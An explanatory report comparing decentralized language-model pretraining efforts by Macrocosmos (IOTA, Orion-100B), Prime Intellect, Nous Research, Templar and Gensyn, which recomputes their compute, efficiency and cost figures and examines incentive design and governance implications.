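# Macrocosmos's decentralized pretraining results compared with Prime Intellect, Nous Research, Templar and Gensyn

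## How can a language model be trained over the internet, and what makes one result comparable with another?

Decentralized pretraining means training a language model from scratch on machines in separate places, connected only by the ordinary internet. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Companies normally do this in data centers, on thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) that exchange results over very fast cables. A few smaller organizations want to do without the data center. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), an article by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, describes the underlying hope that many small data centers and individual owners could pool their spare hardware for a training run larger than any of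 them could manage alone.

Macrocosmos runs Subnet 9 of the Bittensor blockchain network, where it develops a training system called IOTA. In June 2026 it announced Orion-100B, a training run for a model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which it described as the largest of its kind. Prime Intellect trained the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 in 2024 on hardware from outside contributors. Nous Research develops training methods that need little communication, such as DisTrO, and set up the Psyche network, on which it has trained a 40-billion-parameter model called Consilience. Templar, a Bittensor project of the company Covenant AI, produced the 72-billion-parameter Covenant-72B. Gensyn is a startup with $43 million in funding. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) lists it among the most prominent in the field.

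### How Bittensor pays for training

Bittensor consists of separate task markets called subnets. In each one, participants called miners do the subnet's work, validators score it, and the network pays both in its own cryptocurrency tokens. Because participants don't need contracts with each other, the scoring has to catch miners who collect tokens without doing the work. The two training subnets do this differently.

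On Templar's Subnet 3, the validator applies a miner's proposed update to the model and measures whether the model's error on a small sample of text goes down. It also compares the gain on text assigned to that miner with the gain on other text. If the update helps more on the other text, the miner gets a negative score, since it may well have copied someone else's work (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). In Macrocosmos's design, a validator reruns part of a miner's computation and checks that the results agree, and miners do not know when a validator is watching them (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025, *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*).

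### Why ordinary training needs fast links

At each training step, the machines process a batch of text and compute a gradient, which is a list of small corrections, one for every parameter. The simplest way to divide the work is data parallelism, in which every participant holds the whole model, trains on different data and shares its updates with the others. In the basic version, they do this after every batch.

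Epoch AI calculated how long the data transfers would take if DeepSeek v3 were trained over 60 Mbps connections, a typical home upload speed. The model has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which requires about 235,000 updates at 63 million tokens per batch. For each update, a participant must send and receive 671 billion 32-bit numbers, which takes about 8 days. The transfers alone would take about 5,000 years for the whole run. By the same arithmetic, the largest model that could synchronize in under ten minutes has about 600 million parameters. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that links inside a cluster carry more than 200 Gb/s, which is over 3,000 times the speed of the home connection.

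### Synchronizing less often

One way round the problem is to keep data parallelism and communicate rarely. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, worked out the method on which Prime Intellect, Templar and Macrocosmos all build. Every participant starts a round from the same model and takes H training steps alone, on its own share of the data. These are the inner steps. It then subtracts the parameters it has reached from the parameters it started with, and the difference, called the pseudo-gradient, is all that it shares. With k participants, shared parameters θ, and θᵢ for participant i's parameters after its inner steps, the round ends like this:

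Δ = (1/k) × Σᵢ (θ − θᵢ), and then θ(new) = OuterOpt(θ, Δ)

OuterOpt is a second optimizer, which applies the averaged change to the shared model. The next round begins from the result.

Douillard and colleagues tested this with eight participants and H = 500 on a model of 150 million parameters. The model reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for a conventional run that used the same amount of compute and communicated 500 times as often. At H = 1,000, perplexity was only 2.9% higher than at H = 50. But none of the models tested had more than 400 million parameters, and later evidence is less favorable. Epoch AI draws on *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), a study of how DiLoCo behaves as models grow, and finds that going from one copy of the model to eight reduces quality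 as much as losing a third of the compute. A naive extrapolation to 10,000 participants implies that the same performance would take six times as much compute.

Participants can also reduce the amount of data they send. Quantization writes each number in fewer bits. Sparsification sends only the largest entries, and the participant keeps the rest to add to later rounds so that less information is lost. With Templar's settings, a participant sends 64 of every 4,096 values in the pseudo-gradient, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction, in addition to the saving from synchronizing only every 30 steps.

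Memory is the harder limit. Every participant must hold the whole model and the optimizer's state, so the participant with the least memory limits how large a model the network can train. Templar expected each participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-center GPUs. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz prices such a machine at about $50 an hour. Cruz writes for Macrocosmos and is arguing for a rival design, but the hardware requirement comes from Templar's paper.

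### Cutting the model into pieces

The alternative design is pipeline parallelism, which divides the model's layers among the participants. Each participant runs a few layers and passes the intermediate results, called activations, to whoever holds the next few. After the last layer, the corrections travel back along the chain. Several participants can hold copies of the same layers, so most such systems combine the pipeline with data parallelism. Splitting the layers greatly reduces the memory each participant needs. Long (2024), in *Decentralized Training Looms*, puts a single layer of Meta's Llama 3 70B at about 2 GB, which fits on a consumer graphics card.

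The drawback is that data must cross the internet between each pair of neighbors in the chain during every training step. In Orion-100B, one such transfer would have been 140.6 MB without compression and taken about 19 seconds on a 60 Mbps line. Quinque and colleagues estimate that a pipeline over the internet must compress its traffic by a factor of 100 to 300 to match the transfer times of a data center.

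Compressing activations is also riskier than compressing gradients. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. Activations contain little of the redundancy that makes gradients easy to compress, and approximation errors at one layer pass into the next and build up with depth. Fine-tuning experiments from outside the decentralized-training companies fit this explanation. In *Does compressing activations help model parallel training?* (2023), accuracy fell as more layers were compressed, and compressing the first few layers reduced accuracy the most.

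Ramasinghe and colleagues at the startup Pluralis propose a way to reduce the traffic between neighboring pipeline stages. They constrain some of the model's weight matrices during training so that the activations, after a known component is subtracted, always lie in a small subspace that both stages know in advance. The sender transmits only coordinates within that subspace, and the receiver rebuilds the original exactly. In their tests, this cut traffic by up to 100 times, and the model learned as well over links as slow as 80 Mbps as it did on data-center connections. Pluralis has since tried pipeline training in the open. *Agora* (2026) reports that 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer GPUs, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. These results leave little doubt that pipelines can work over the internet, but it is still unclear how large a model they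 can train in a full run.

In theory, widening a model's layers should reduce communication relative to computation in pipeline training. In *SWARM Parallelism*, Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) consider a simplified pipeline in which each stage multiplies two n × n matrices and sends on the result. The multiplication takes on the order of n³ operations, while the result contains n² numbers. Doubling n therefore increases computation eightfold and traffic fourfold, so each machine does twice as much computation for every number it sends. They call this the square-cube law. Lengthening the pipeline with more machines adds connections but doesn't change the ratio of computation to traffic at each one. Data parallelism doesn't benefit in the same way from wider layers, because its traffic grows with the number of parameters.

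In a pipeline, one missing participant can stall the whole chain. To prevent this, the same paper proposes having several machines serve each stage and routing each piece of work separately, around any machine that has dropped out.

### Measuring a run

The usual measure of a run's size is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into it. For a dense model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, a good estimate is

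training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 counts two operations per parameter per token in the forward pass (a multiplication and an addition) and four in the backward pass. For INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × 10²² FLOP.

Parameter count alone does not measure how much training a model has had. Suppose one group trains an 80-billion-parameter model on 5 billion tokens, and another trains an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion. The first run takes 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP and the second takes 4.8 × 10²², or twenty times as much. Parameter count does affect the engineering, since a bigger model is harder to fit into memory and to connect across machines. But press coverage often treats it as the size of the run. *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*, an article from TAO Daily, a site that covers Bittensor,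 ranks Orion-100B above Covenant-72B on "scale" without distinguishing parameter count from training compute.

Efficiency figures also need care, because they can refer to either of two percentages. Compute utilization is the share of a run's elapsed time that the machines spend training instead of synchronizing or waiting. Templar's machines trained for 20 minutes and then synchronized for 70 seconds, a compute utilization of 94.5%. A project can raise this figure by synchronizing less often, at some risk to quality, so it is hard to interpret without knowing H. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the share of the hardware's peak arithmetic speed that goes into training the model. It is always much lower, because GPUs do not reach their peak speed in real training.

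*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) reports a compute utilization of 83 to 96% and an MFU of 36.2 to 41.4% for the same run. If the low figures belong together and the high figures do too, dividing MFU by utilization gives about 43% in both cases, which suggests that the reported MFU already includes the time lost to synchronizing. Cruz's MFU figure of 30.8% for Orion-100B covers only the training phase. Multiplying it by that run's compute utilization, 81.8%, gives a comparable figure of about 25%.

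### Four properties that announcements merge

Calling a model "decentralized" can mean any of four things. The weakest is that it was trained on machines in different places. One company can arrange this by itself with rented hardware, as Macrocosmos did for Orion-100B in five American data centers. Kryś and colleagues want to call such runs "distributed" and reserve "decentralised" for those in which a community supplies the compute and no central body coordinates it, but few in the industry make this distinction.

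A training run is permissionless if anyone who meets the technical requirements can join without the organizer's approval, and whitelisted if the organizer must approve each participant. Lidin and colleagues class Covenant-72B as permissionless, and INTELLECT-1 and Consilience as whitelisted. People who are allowed to join a permissionless run may not be able to afford it. Cruz calls Covenant-72B permissionless "in the protocol sense but emphatically not in the participation sense" because of what a participant must own. A permissionless run can also have central control. Templar's validator decides which updates enter the model, at most 20 in each round, and IOTA's central orchestrator assigns layers to miners and tells them when to merge their work.

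Comparability also depends on whether each run was completed, meaning that the model trained on all the text planned for it. A run of a few days can show that machines stay connected and that the error falls, but it cannot rule out later problems. Templar's engineers, for example, saw progress level off after about 110,000 inner steps and had to reduce the outer learning rate before it resumed.

Whether a model is useful is a separate question, which only tests against other models can settle. In mid-2025, Kryś and colleagues observed that the decentralized models of the time did worse on benchmarks than other models of similar size. They were unsure how much to read into this, because the projects had mostly aimed to show that such training was feasible.

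### Why AI governance researchers follow the field

Many proposals for monitoring AI development assume that large training runs happen in a few data centers that governments can find and whose owners they can hold to account. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this assumption "increasingly fragile". *Beyond Training* (2026) says that when sites communicate rarely during training, the computing and traffic at any one of them can look like ordinary, non-AI work. If a network had no central operator, a regulator would also have nobody to order to stop the training, although Kryś and colleagues noted in 2025 that no training protocol was yet fully decentralized.

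In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, say the worry is overstated. According to research cited in the article, only around a dozen companies own data centers that could supply the compute for a frontier model, even across several sites. This is a good answer for runs that large companies divide among their own data centers, but a weaker one for a network of strangers, whose compute depends on how much hardware the network can attract. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized pretraining runs used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier models. It found that the compute used in decentralized runs had been growing by about 20 times a year, against 5 times for frontier models, but still judged it unlikely that decentralized runs would catch up this decade.

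## What has Macrocosmos trained, and what did it show?

Subnet 9's first models came from a contest that began in November 2023. Each miner trained a complete language model alone and uploaded it to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Validators downloaded the entries and measured their perplexity on random samples from a large public dataset of web text. A newer model had to beat an older one by at least 0.5%, so copying the leader and changing it slightly earned nothing. The best model received about 96% of the reward. Macrocosmos' *LLM pretraining* (2024), the white paper on the contest, puts the miners' total earnings at about $5 million.

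Miners could take the current leader and train it further, so improvements built up over time. But no two miners ever worked on the same model together, and this was not decentralized pretraining in the sense used here. The white paper compares two of the winners with well-known models on three datasets (the figures are perplexities, so lower is better):

| Model | Parameters | Wikitext103 | Falcon RefinedWeb | FineWeb Edu |
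|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subnet 9, 700M contest | 769M | 15.89 | 15.57 | 15.21 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774M | 19.50 | 23.89 | 19.5 |
| Subnet 9, 7B contest | 6.9B | 7.08 | 13.65 | 8.59 |
| Falcon-7B | 6.9B | 6.56 | 11.06 | 9.94 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.2B | 4.93 | 9.11 | 7.18 |

The smaller winner beat GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, on all three. The larger one beat Falcon-7B only on FineWeb Edu, the dataset validators used for scoring. It lost to Falcon-7B on the other two and to Mistral-7B on all three, so the white paper's conclusion that it matched Falcon-7B "across every benchmark test" is wrong. Quinque and colleagues later cited the white paper for the claim that Subnet 9 models of up to 14 billion parameters had beaten GPT-2 Large and Falcon-7B, and *Subnet 9 IOTA*, a page of Macrocosmos's documentation, makes a similar claim. But the white paper contains no results for the 14-billion-parameter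 contest, which had not opened when the paper came out.

The rules also encouraged miners to hoard better models, because a miner in first place earned nothing extra by publishing one until a rival caught up. Macrocosmos also knew of ways to sabotage a published model so that it still worked but nobody could train it further, such as shrinking certain weights until their gradients nearly vanished. And no model could be larger than one miner could afford to train. Will Squires, the company's chief executive, told Kassab in *An Interview with Will Squires from Macrocosmos* that the design had matured but still could not compete with centralized labs.

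### How IOTA works

IOTA replaced the contest in June 2025. All the miners now train one model together as a pipeline, under a central orchestrator.

After the orchestrator assigns a new miner its layers, the miner waits for the next full synchronization, copies the weights and optimizer state from miners that already hold the same layers, and starts work. Miners at the front of the pipeline also read the training text, and those at the end also compute the error.

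Because some machines are much slower than others, the orchestrator sets a minimum number of batches instead of waiting for every miner to finish the same amount of work. Once enough miners have reached the minimum, they merge their weights, leaving out any miner that has done less.

For the merge itself, IOTA uses a procedure called butterfly all-reduce. Suppose N miners hold the same layers. The system cuts the weights into N(N − 1)/2 pieces, one for every possible pair of miners. Both members of a pair download their piece from all the other miners, average the copies and upload the result. If their answers differ, at least one of them has made a mistake or cheated. A piece is lost only if both members of its pair fail, so when k miners fail,

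share of weights lost = k(k − 1) / (N(N − 1))

If five of 50 miners fail, 0.8% of the weights are lost, and if 17 fail, 11% are lost. Each miner transfers between four and five times the size of its own layers, however many miners take part. Two miners who share a piece could still cheat in the same way, but miners do not know who shares their pieces.

A miner that passes the validator's check earns pay based on how many batches it has carried through the backward pass, and each score expires after a fixed time. This removes the reason to hoard. Unlike in the contest, miners cannot profit from finding a better way to train, because any departure from the prescribed computation would fail the check.

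Quinque and colleagues also proposed a finer scoring method, CLASP, which estimates each miner's effect on the model's error from the routes batches take through the network. They left it out of the first release. Their evidence was a simulation of 25 miners, in which they assumed a cheater raises the error by 10%.

### A failed launch and a smaller test bed

In its first public run, Macrocosmos let anyone join in training a 15-billion-parameter model split into five stages. The system was designed to handle overload and deliberate attacks, but according to Cruz, it "fell over almost immediately" from a combination of the two.

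In July 2025 the company scaled back to a 1.5-billion-parameter model split into three stages. Between August 2025 and April 2026 it ran more than 700 experiments with models of this size, on almost 15 trillion tokens in total, and increased the system's throughput about tenfold. By the usual formula, the experiments used about 1.35 × 10²³ FLOP, some 200 times the training compute that Orion-100B later received. But the runs were short, averaging about 21 billion tokens each, and Cruz says they were meant to make the system reliable rather than to produce a useful model.

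### Does ResBM compress without loss?

IOTA could not have grown much without better compression of activations. Each transformer layer adds its output to its input. The running total, called the residual stream, passes through the whole model and keeps training stable. When Quinque and colleagues put narrow layers between the blocks to reduce traffic, the model learned much more slowly, which they attributed to the interruption of this stream.

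Aboudib, Lopez Portillo and colleagues (2026), in *ResBM*, present the company's solution. At the end of one pipeline stage, a small network called an encoder reduces the 4,096 numbers that represent each token to 32, a 128-fold reduction. A decoder at the start of the next stage expands them again. A shortcut carries part of the residual stream around both. If x is the stream before the stage's last feed-forward layer (FFN), E the encoder and D the decoder, then

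sent = (first 32 entries of x) + E(FFN(x))

next x = (sent, filled out with zeros) + Attention(D(sent))

The encoder and decoder learn along with the rest of the model. Cruz calls ResBM "lossless", but it is not lossless in the usual sense, because the receiver cannot recover the original exactly. According to the paper, a compressed model learns as well as an uncompressed one.

The main evidence is a set of runs with a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 26 billion tokens. Final perplexity was 21.75 without compression, 21.77 with 128-fold compression, and slightly better, at 21.60, with 100-fold compression. But the runs also differed in their optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. The compressed models used Muon, and the uncompressed one used AdamW, an older standard. Aboudib and colleagues show in an appendix that Muon also makes the uncompressed model learn faster.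 They kept AdamW for the baseline because earlier work on compression had used it. That is a reasonable way to compare methods, but it can't show that compression doesn't worsen perplexity.

A shorter test in the same paper used AdamW for both the compressed and uncompressed models. After 12 hours, the uncompressed model on a fast connection had reached a loss of 3.86. The model with 128-fold compression had reached 4.05, a perplexity about 21% higher, even though it had processed slightly more text. With Muon, the compressed model reached 3.98. The gap would probably shrink with more training, since the compressed models in the long runs also started slowly and caught up. Still, the results fit a simpler explanation, that compression does some harm and Muon makes up for it.

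ResBM also did better than Pluralis's subspace method whenever the two used the same optimizer. It is more practical because it works with standard optimizers, while the Pluralis method needs a modified AdamW and periodic updates to the shared subspace. The comparison is weaker evidence, because no official code was available and Macrocosmos had to write its own version of the Pluralis method.

The speed gain is much clearer. On 80 Mbps links, training was 11 to 13 times faster with ResBM than with uncompressed activations. At 800 Mbps and above, ResBM made almost no difference to training speed for a model of this size.

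### Orion-100B

For Orion-100B, Macrocosmos rented 48 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs from several providers. It divided the model's 90 transformer blocks into 16 stages, with one GPU per stage, and ran three copies of the pipeline. ResBM compressed the activations 64-fold. In each cycle, the machines trained for about 100 minutes, or roughly ten inner steps, then spent 22 minutes uploading and merging their weights. The run covered 1.1 billion tokens in about two days, and Cruz says the company stopped it because of the cost. At the price he quotes, $1.25 per GPU per hour, the rental would have cost only about $3,000.

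Cruz reports that training was stable and that the three copies of the model stayed consistent. Some machines were slow to upload their weights, but the run continued. This is good evidence that a pipeline of this length can work across separate data centers. We can infer very little from it about how a full training run would go, because each copy took only about 280 steps over the 28 cycles that Cruz plots. Aboudib and colleagues treat 20 tokens per parameter as compute-optimal, which for 100 billion parameters would be 2 trillion tokens, about 1,800 times what Orion received. At the reported speed, the same 48 GPUs would need more than eight years to process that many tokens.

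The connections were also far better than a home user's. The median upload speed was 856 Mbps, fast enough to send even an uncompressed activation in 1.3 seconds.

Cruz proposes to reduce the time lost to synchronizing by taking 100 inner steps between merges instead of 10. He correctly calculates that this would raise compute utilization from 81.8% to 97.8%. He expects no effect on quality because other work has found DiLoCo stable at up to 500 steps. Orion's results cannot support that expectation, because with 100 steps between merges it would have synchronized fewer than three times.

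### Do the efficiency figures agree?

Cruz gives an average training throughput of about 9,000 tokens per second and an average MFU of 30.8%. These figures can be checked against each other and against the token total. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic normally used for training, and a 100-billion-parameter model needs about 6 × 10¹¹ operations per token.

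| Calculated from | Tokens per second | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| The reported throughput | 9,000 | 36% |
| The reported MFU | 7,700 | 30.8% |
| 1.1 billion tokens in 28 training phases | 6,500 | 26% |

At 9,000 tokens per second, 28 cycles would have covered 1.5 billion tokens instead of 1.1 billion. The averages may come from different parts of the run, but the article does not explain the difference. Even the lowest figure is respectable for a pipeline running over the internet.

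The claim that Orion trained at about 65% of the speed of co-located machines implies that those machines would reach an MFU of about 47%. The claim needs a larger correction because it counts only the training phases. With synchronization pauses included, Orion's speed falls to about 53% of theirs, assuming that co-located machines lose almost no time to synchronizing.

### "Globally distributed" and "heterogeneous"

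Cruz describes Orion's hardware as "globally distributed", although all five data centers were in the United States. Macrocosmos' *The Case for Liquid Training* calls the hardware "heterogeneous". The providers and connection speeds varied, but every GPU was the same model.

Further down, Cruz more cautiously calls the run a "system viability demonstration" and lists mixed hardware, interruptible machines, untrusted participants and consumer computers as later steps. That is a fair defense of a two-day test, but IOTA was built to handle these conditions, and the company's last reported attempt at a large permissionless run was the one that collapsed in June 2025. Squires had told Kassab that rivals were mostly running permissioned "friends and family" projects, and that decentralized training could not become economically competitive without permissionless scaling. By that standard, Orion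 has not yet shown that decentralized training can compete economically.

### Is it cheaper?

The main cost comparison in Cruz's article is between one copy of Orion's pipeline, at $20 an hour, and the machine that a participant in Covenant-72B needs, at about $50. A single GPU in Orion costs $1.25 an hour, so joining would certainly be cheaper. Whether the training is cheaper depends on how much computing the money buys. With Nvidia's specifications for both chips, the comparison looks like this:

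| | Orion replica | Covenant peer |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 16 × A100 | 8 × B200 |
| Price per hour | $20 | $50 |
| Memory | 1,280 GB | 1,440 GB |
| Peak speed (10¹⁵ operations per second) | 5.0 | 18 |
| Hourly price per 10¹⁵ operations per second | $4.00 | $2.80 |

Orion's replica offers nearly as much memory for 40% of the price, which is an advantage when the difficulty is fitting a large model in memory. But it costs over 40% more per unit of peak computing speed. The cost of training depends on the speed a run achieves in practice. Orion's MFU was about 25%, including the synchronization pauses, so the B200 machine would be cheaper to train on as long as its MFU stayed above about 17%. INTELLECT-1, which also used data parallelism, reported an MFU of at least 36%. Cruz also compares the lowest price at which someone could assemble a replica, $20, with an approximate market rate of $50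 for the B200 machine.

An A100 would have to cost less than about $0.87 an hour to match the B200 on peak speed per dollar. Cruz hopes to reach that price with interruptible machines, which he says can be up to 90% cheaper, but Orion did not test them, and B200 owners could offer discounts too. *The Case for Liquid Training* puts Orion's cost at 30% of that of centralized training but doesn't show how the company calculated the figure.

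### Idle machines and home computers

Macrocosmos wants to build a business on IOTA that it calls "liquid training." Companies that run AI models for customers need enough GPUs for the busiest hours, and many of those GPUs are idle the rest of the time. Training could use the idle GPUs if it could stop when customers needed them and restart afterward. In the company's example, raising a fleet's productive use from 60% to 85% lowers the fixed cost of each useful GPU-hour by about 30%.

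The arithmetic is correct, but the plan depends on training that tolerates constant interruptions. Orion's MFU averaged 30.8% over the run but reached 38% during a six-hour stretch when no machines joined or left. If departures and replacements caused most of that difference, they slowed training by about a fifth, even on rented data-center machines.

Train at Home, the part of IOTA already open to the public, is an app that lets people contribute their own computers. It began on Macs and opened to everyone in February 2026, according to The TAO Daily. The TAO Daily's *Training AI Without Data Centres*, a summary of an interview with Cruz, reports 2,500 downloads in the first two weeks and about 500 active machines. The goal was to have 5,000 machines by mid-year, enough to train a model of around 70 billion parameters, and eventually to bring the price down to 10 to 20% of that of centralized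 training. In the Orion article, Cruz says Train at Home could in theory train large models but needs more work before its speed and learning would be acceptable.

A permissionless run with a smaller model began on June 3, 2026. According to The TAO Daily's *128 Strangers, 5 Minutes, 5 TAO, One Model*, Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves, known as Const, used IOTA to start training a 3-billion-parameter model on 128 machines belonging to different people. The target was 50 billion tokens. Reaching it would take about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, more than the 6.6 × 10²⁰ used for Orion-100B, under conditions much closer to those IOTA was designed for. The article appeared just after the run started and gives no results. Macrocosmos had promised pilot customers for the second half of 2026, but as of early December it does not appear to have named any, released Orion's weights or reported a second Orion run.

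## What have the other projects trained, and how large were their runs beside Macrocosmos's?

The three large runs outside Macrocosmos all used data parallelism but differed in how often participants communicated, what they sent and who could join. Gensyn has published work on decentralized training but has no pretraining run of comparable size.

### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 over 42 days in October and November 2024. The run began with 4 nodes, each a server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, and peaked at 14. Thirty approved contributors, including companies and individuals, supplied the servers from three continents.

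Each node took 100 inner steps, which lasted about 38 minutes, and then shared its pseudo-gradient using 8 bits per value instead of 32. The software divided the range within six standard deviations of the mean into 256 equal buckets and sent only each value's bucket number. Synchronizing a hundredth as often and sending a quarter as many bits each time reduced traffic 400-fold.

Distance still slowed training. Jaghouar and colleagues report that synchronizing took a median of 103 seconds with all the nodes in the United States and 469 seconds with nodes on three continents. MFU fell from 43.3% without any communication to 41.4% within the United States and about 36% worldwide. The nodes passed their data around a ring, so the slowest link limited the speed of the whole exchange. Prime Intellect therefore kept measuring the connections and reordering the ring to make its slowest link as fast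 as possible.

Training went smoothly when nodes joined or left one at a time. When 4 of 12 nodes disappeared at once, it became unstable and the team went back to a saved copy of the model. Permissionless networks could have the same problem, since many owners might leave together if the pay fell.

Prime Intellect then moved from pretraining to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts and training favors the better ones. Generating the attempts takes most of the compute, and contributors can do it with a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date, so slow connections matter much less than in pretraining. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that the company trained this way on a permissionless network of consumer GPUs, starting from an existing model, QwQ-32B. According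 to Epoch AI, more than 800 nodes took part, and generating the attempts used four times as much compute as the training itself.

Prime Intellect went back to centralized hardware for INTELLECT-3, a larger reinforcement learning run. By October 2026 it was building infrastructure for large groups of AI agents, as Thomas, Müller and Karten (2026) describe in *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust*. It does not appear to have attempted another decentralized pretraining run since INTELLECT-1.

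### Nous Research and Consilience

Nous Research kept the usual practice of sharing updates after every training step but made the updates very small. Its method, DisTrO, grew out of an optimizer called DeMo. Many optimizers follow a running average of recent gradients, called the momentum. In DeMo each node builds up its own momentum, whereas in ordinary training every node has the same one.

At each step, a node converts its momentum into frequencies with the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG uses to compress images. It sends the values and positions of the strongest components, and the other nodes reverse the transform and apply the result to the model. DeMo selects the strongest components at any frequency, because always discarding more of the high frequencies, as JPEG does, would bias training over time. Weaker components stay in the node's momentum and can build up until they are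 strong enough to send.

Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes two improvements. Nodes now send only the sign of each component, which makes messages more than three times smaller. They also train on the next batch while the last updates are still being sent, and apply each update two steps late. If the transfer takes less time than the training step, the GPUs never have to wait.

On Psyche, a program on the Solana blockchain coordinates the run. It keeps the list of participants, moves the run from one phase to the next and supplies the random numbers used to assign training data and choose who checks whom. The nodes send updates directly to each other. Participants can join or leave between blocks of, for example, 500 steps.

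Psyche had no reliable way to catch cheats when Consilience started. Two honest machines can get slightly different results from the same data, because rounding depends on the order in which numbers are added. A checker must therefore allow some difference to avoid rejecting honest work, but if it allows too much, an attacker can gradually steer the model. Nous called a practical solution "still an open problem" and began with a network limited to approved participants.

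Nous Research planned to train Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model, on 20 trillion tokens, which would have taken 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Lidin and colleagues report that the model from the first run was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, or 6% of the plan. That still took nearly five times the training compute of INTELLECT-1. Nous Research said in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that the run had shown that training over the internet worked at this size, and that the company was now "moving from provability to performance."

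Nous first planned a series of small experiments to find a better mix of training data. Since then, its main product from Psyche has been Hermes 4.3, a 36-billion-parameter model. According to Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3*, 24 nodes trained it at an average of 144,000 tokens per second. That run covered only post-training, the shorter stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. ByteDance had already done the pretraining.

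### Templar and Covenant-72B

Templar's method, SparseLoCo, combines DiLoCo with very heavy compression. After its 30 inner steps, each peer (Templar's word for a participant) adds its pseudo-gradient, Δ, to a store, e, of everything it has not yet sent. The round then ends like this:

sent = Q(top-k(0.95 × e + Δ))

new e = 0.95 × e + Δ − sent

Top-k keeps only the largest values, and Q rounds them to 2 bits. The store, called error feedback, shrinks by 5% each round, so half of an unsent value is gone after about 14 rounds. Lidin and colleagues' claim that the store allows this much compression "without information loss" is therefore too strong.

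Templar's scoring system, Gauntlet, determines whose updates count. Templar's *Checkpoint One* explains that anyone can join by setting up online storage for their updates and posting its location and a key on the blockchain. The validator runs quick checks on everyone, such as whether a peer's model matches the current version. Each round, it measures how updates from only some of the peers affect the model's error, and it keeps a running ranking so that one lucky or unlucky sample does not decide a score. It also rescales unusually large updates so that no peer can dominate the average.

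*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025), the original Gauntlet paper, presents this as a way to reward peers for improving on the prescribed procedure, for example by training on more data than required. IOTA's validators would reject such a change.

An average of 24.4 peers were active in each round of Covenant-72B's training, and the validator used the work of 16.9 on average. At least 70 peers took part over the whole run. Fewer contributed than the team had planned for, so the team had to lengthen the training schedule to reach 1.1 trillion tokens.

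The reported connection speeds are hard to reconcile with the synchronization time. With Templar's compression, one peer's update is about 2 GB, and in a full round a peer must download 19 of them. That would take about ten minutes at 500 Mbps, the limit that Lidin and colleagues give for each node, but they report 70 seconds for the whole synchronization. The numbers roughly agree if the limit applied to each of a peer's eight GPUs, but then a peer needed a connection of about 4 Gbps. Either way, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) is surely wrong to say that the miners used "home internet connections", since each needed at least eight B200 GPUs.

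The paper also gives enough detail to estimate MFU. Each peer processed 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens at every step, or about 11.8 million tokens per round. On eight B200s, that is an MFU of about 22%, including the pauses. Such a machine becomes cheaper to train on than Orion's pipeline at about 17%, and at Cruz's prices, each operation cost about a fifth less than on Orion. But the validator discarded almost a third of the work, and counting the machines that did it makes Covenant-72B slightly more expensive. Orion used only trusted machines and had no reason to discard work, so a permissionless version of it would probably cost more too.

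### What became of Subnet 3

Covenant AI left Bittensor on April 9, 2026. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping effective control over a network he describes as decentralized. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Dare said Steeves had suspended token payments to Covenant's subnets, taken away the team's power to moderate its own channels and sold tokens to put pressure on the company. Bittensor's token fell 15% within two hours. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* reports that Steeves replied the next day that he has no power to suspend the payments. The two had previously worked together on the Gauntlet paper, which Steeves co-authored.

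Four days after the announcement, Steeves restarted Subnet 3 with a contest called Teutonic. The miner with the best model receives all the subnet's rewards until somebody trains a better one. Like the contest Macrocosmos abandoned in 2025, Teutonic is not decentralized pretraining in the sense used here.

Steeves promised far more than Templar had delivered. "We are going to train 1 Trillion," he wrote on Discord, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live*, and BlockEden.xyz reported a schedule of about four weeks. At 20 tokens per parameter, training a dense model with 1 trillion parameters would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Finishing in four weeks would require over 700 times the speed of the Covenant-72B run. A model that uses only some of its parameters for each token would need less compute, but the schedule was still unrealistic.

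The contest from June 2 to August 10 produced a model with 8.6 billion parameters, which Teutonic markets as 10 billion. *Teutonic-I 10B*, dendriteholdings' official description of the model, reports 2,163 duels and 203 changes of leader. In each duel, the challenger and the leading model predicted the same text, and the challenger won only if its advantage was unlikely to be due to chance. Miners chose their own data, hardware and training time, so the total compute is unknown.

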